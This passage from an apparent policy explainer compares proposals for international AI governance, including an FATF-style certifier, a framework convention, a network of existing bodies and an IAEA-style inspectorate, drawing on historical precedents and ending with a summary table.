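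The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty, to combat money laundering. The FATF issued its 40 recommendations within a year. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering declined as well.

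Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Unlike an airport turning away a plane, a customs officer checking a product cannot see which AI model helped to design it. An import ban would probably work for large, visible sellers such as cloud companies, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

The organisation would also need common rules to certify compliance with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the twenty jurisdictions regulate similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they cover by both a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. The organisation could start by judging results, as the FATF does with a list of 11 outcomes, and let each country choose how to achieve them.

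### A framework convention with later protocols

States could instead agree on general aims first and on binding details later. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) define a framework convention as a treaty that leaves many obligations open at first and specifies them in later agreements, called protocols. A state could join the convention but refuse a particular protocol. Villalobos and Maas think this may be the most tractable option if the convention has a wide scope and also includes specific duties on which states already agree.

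*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues for the Canadian research institute CIGI, proposes a framework treaty with supporting protocols. The paper covers three challenges: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and making legitimate choices about its future.

The record of framework conventions is very uneven:

- **Ozone:** States signed a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers.
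- **Climate:** States adopted a convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005. Global emissions kept rising.
- **Tobacco:** States adopted a convention in 2003 and a protocol on smuggling in 2012, which took effect in 2018.

Few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, substitutes were available, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody has a harmless substitute for a very capable model.

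Negotiating the convention itself need not take long. The Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years, according to GPPi, a research institute in Berlin. But states might sign the general text, declare success and never agree on a protocol. They could reduce this risk by adopting a first protocol together with the convention. A duty to warn other states about AI agents that break into their systems would be a good candidate, because it would take little effort and would not require anyone to slow down AI development.

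### A network without a new centre

Kerry and colleagues think a central AI body would be premature. They would leave the work to a network of existing organisations, including the OECD, the standards bodies, the safety institutes and the UN. Different groups would lead on different subjects, try different methods and adopt whatever worked. If one failed or moved too slowly, others could continue.

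Kerry and his colleagues take the internet as their main precedent, especially ICANN, a private non-profit organisation that started in 1998. ICANN has kept the domain-name system working ever since, including after its contract with the US government ended in 2016. Kerry worked on ICANN's new arrangements, first as an official and then as a lawyer. He and his colleagues accept that AI raises far more questions of public policy than domain names do.

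A network can also leave a task undone because no member has to take it on. For example, nobody was responsible for making sure Australia heard about the Medicare breach. The network's defenders can answer that governments could give that task to an existing body more quickly than they could found a new one. This works only if someone looks for the gaps. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed both a paper on how the institutions could fit together and a mechanism for making national rules compatible.

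### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international institutions to compare a central body with many separate ones. Its best argument for a central body is the power such a body can have. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body also saves money and makes it easier for small states and charities to take part, because they have to attend fewer meetings.

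Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The climate treaties were meant to reduce such gases, but governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol until 2016.

Large negotiations are slow, which counts against creating a single central body. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. A central body would also face the usual choice between strict rules and wide membership. If companies capture it or it fails to adapt, there may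 be no other body to take over, and its failure could discredit better proposals.

Cihon and colleagues do not think history shows whether one central body would govern AI better than many small ones. A well-designed central body could be better, but a bad one could be worse and hard to replace. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, and whether they coordinate and fill gaps without being told to.

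Six years later, governments have filled the gap in scientific advice, and the safety institutes have begun to coordinate their tests. But no body has authority to limit frontier development, and American and Chinese approaches to standards may be diverging. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes the system as fragmented and proposes a framework centred on the UN.

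The main obstacle is that the United States rejects global governance of AI, and moving everything to the UN would not change that. Cihon and colleagues had warned that the problem might be geopolitical rather than structural. For now, it makes more sense to create small bodies for specific gaps and give them compatible definitions and reporting forms, so that governments can merge them later. The World Trade Organization grew out of earlier trade agreements in a similar way, though that took decades.

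### Whether AI is too different from uranium

An international AI inspectorate could watch the largest training runs, but it could not keep an ability scarce for decades. Advanced chips are a bottleneck for AI, much as enrichment is for nuclear material, since uranium ore is fairly common. However, developers need fewer chips each year to achieve the same ability. A common objection to plans for an AI agency is that the IAEA can count nuclear material, whereas AI has no scarce ingredient and private companies build it. Because advanced chips are a bottleneck, though a weakening one, the claim about scarcity is only partly right.

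Private ownership of AI is less of a problem, since international bodies already set rules for airlines, ships and banks, most of which are run by private companies. The closest precedent is the control of chemical weapons. Many ordinary private factories handle chemicals that could go into weapons, and most of these chemicals are not scarce. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has still been able to inspect such factories since 1997, under rules that protect trade secrets. The treaty took more than a decade to negotiate, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but by 2023 the organisation's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

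In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) outlines a model based on private ownership, in which companies would develop artificial general intelligence and people around the world would be encouraged to buy shares in them. Bostrom offers the model for comparison and does not have great confidence in it. Foreign shareholders could receive part of the profits, but they might not have enough votes to stop an unsafe release, and the companies' home government could still block exports.

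### The proposals compared

The proposals can be combined. For example, a joint laboratory could develop the tests that a certifier requires, and a convention could later add inspections. The laboratory could probably come first because it would need only a few willing countries, while an inspectorate needs the United States and China from the beginning.

| Proposal | Functions served | Conditions needed | How long precedents took |
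|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Checking compliance, controlling inputs | The United States and China admit inspectors, and the limits are measurable | IAEA: 4 years to open, about 17 to full inspections |
| Joint safety laboratory | Safety research | Computing power, access to models, rules on what to publish | CERN: 5 years to found, 8 to its first accelerator |
| Multinational frontier project | Developing AI, sharing access | Tens of billions of dollars, and members who trust each other with the model | Airbus: 5 years to enter service, 34 to overtake Boeing |
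| Certifier of regulators | Setting standards, helping countries apply them, auditing governments | Markets that buy most AI exports take part and agree on minimum rules | ICAO: 3 years to open, 55 to mandatory audits; FATF: under a year to its first rules |
| Framework convention | Setting shared aims, then binding rules | A first protocol that states will accept | From convention to protocol: 2 years for ozone, 5 for climate, 9 for tobacco |
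| Network of existing bodies | Building consensus, making rules compatible | Someone finds the gaps and assigns them | ICANN: 18 years to independence |
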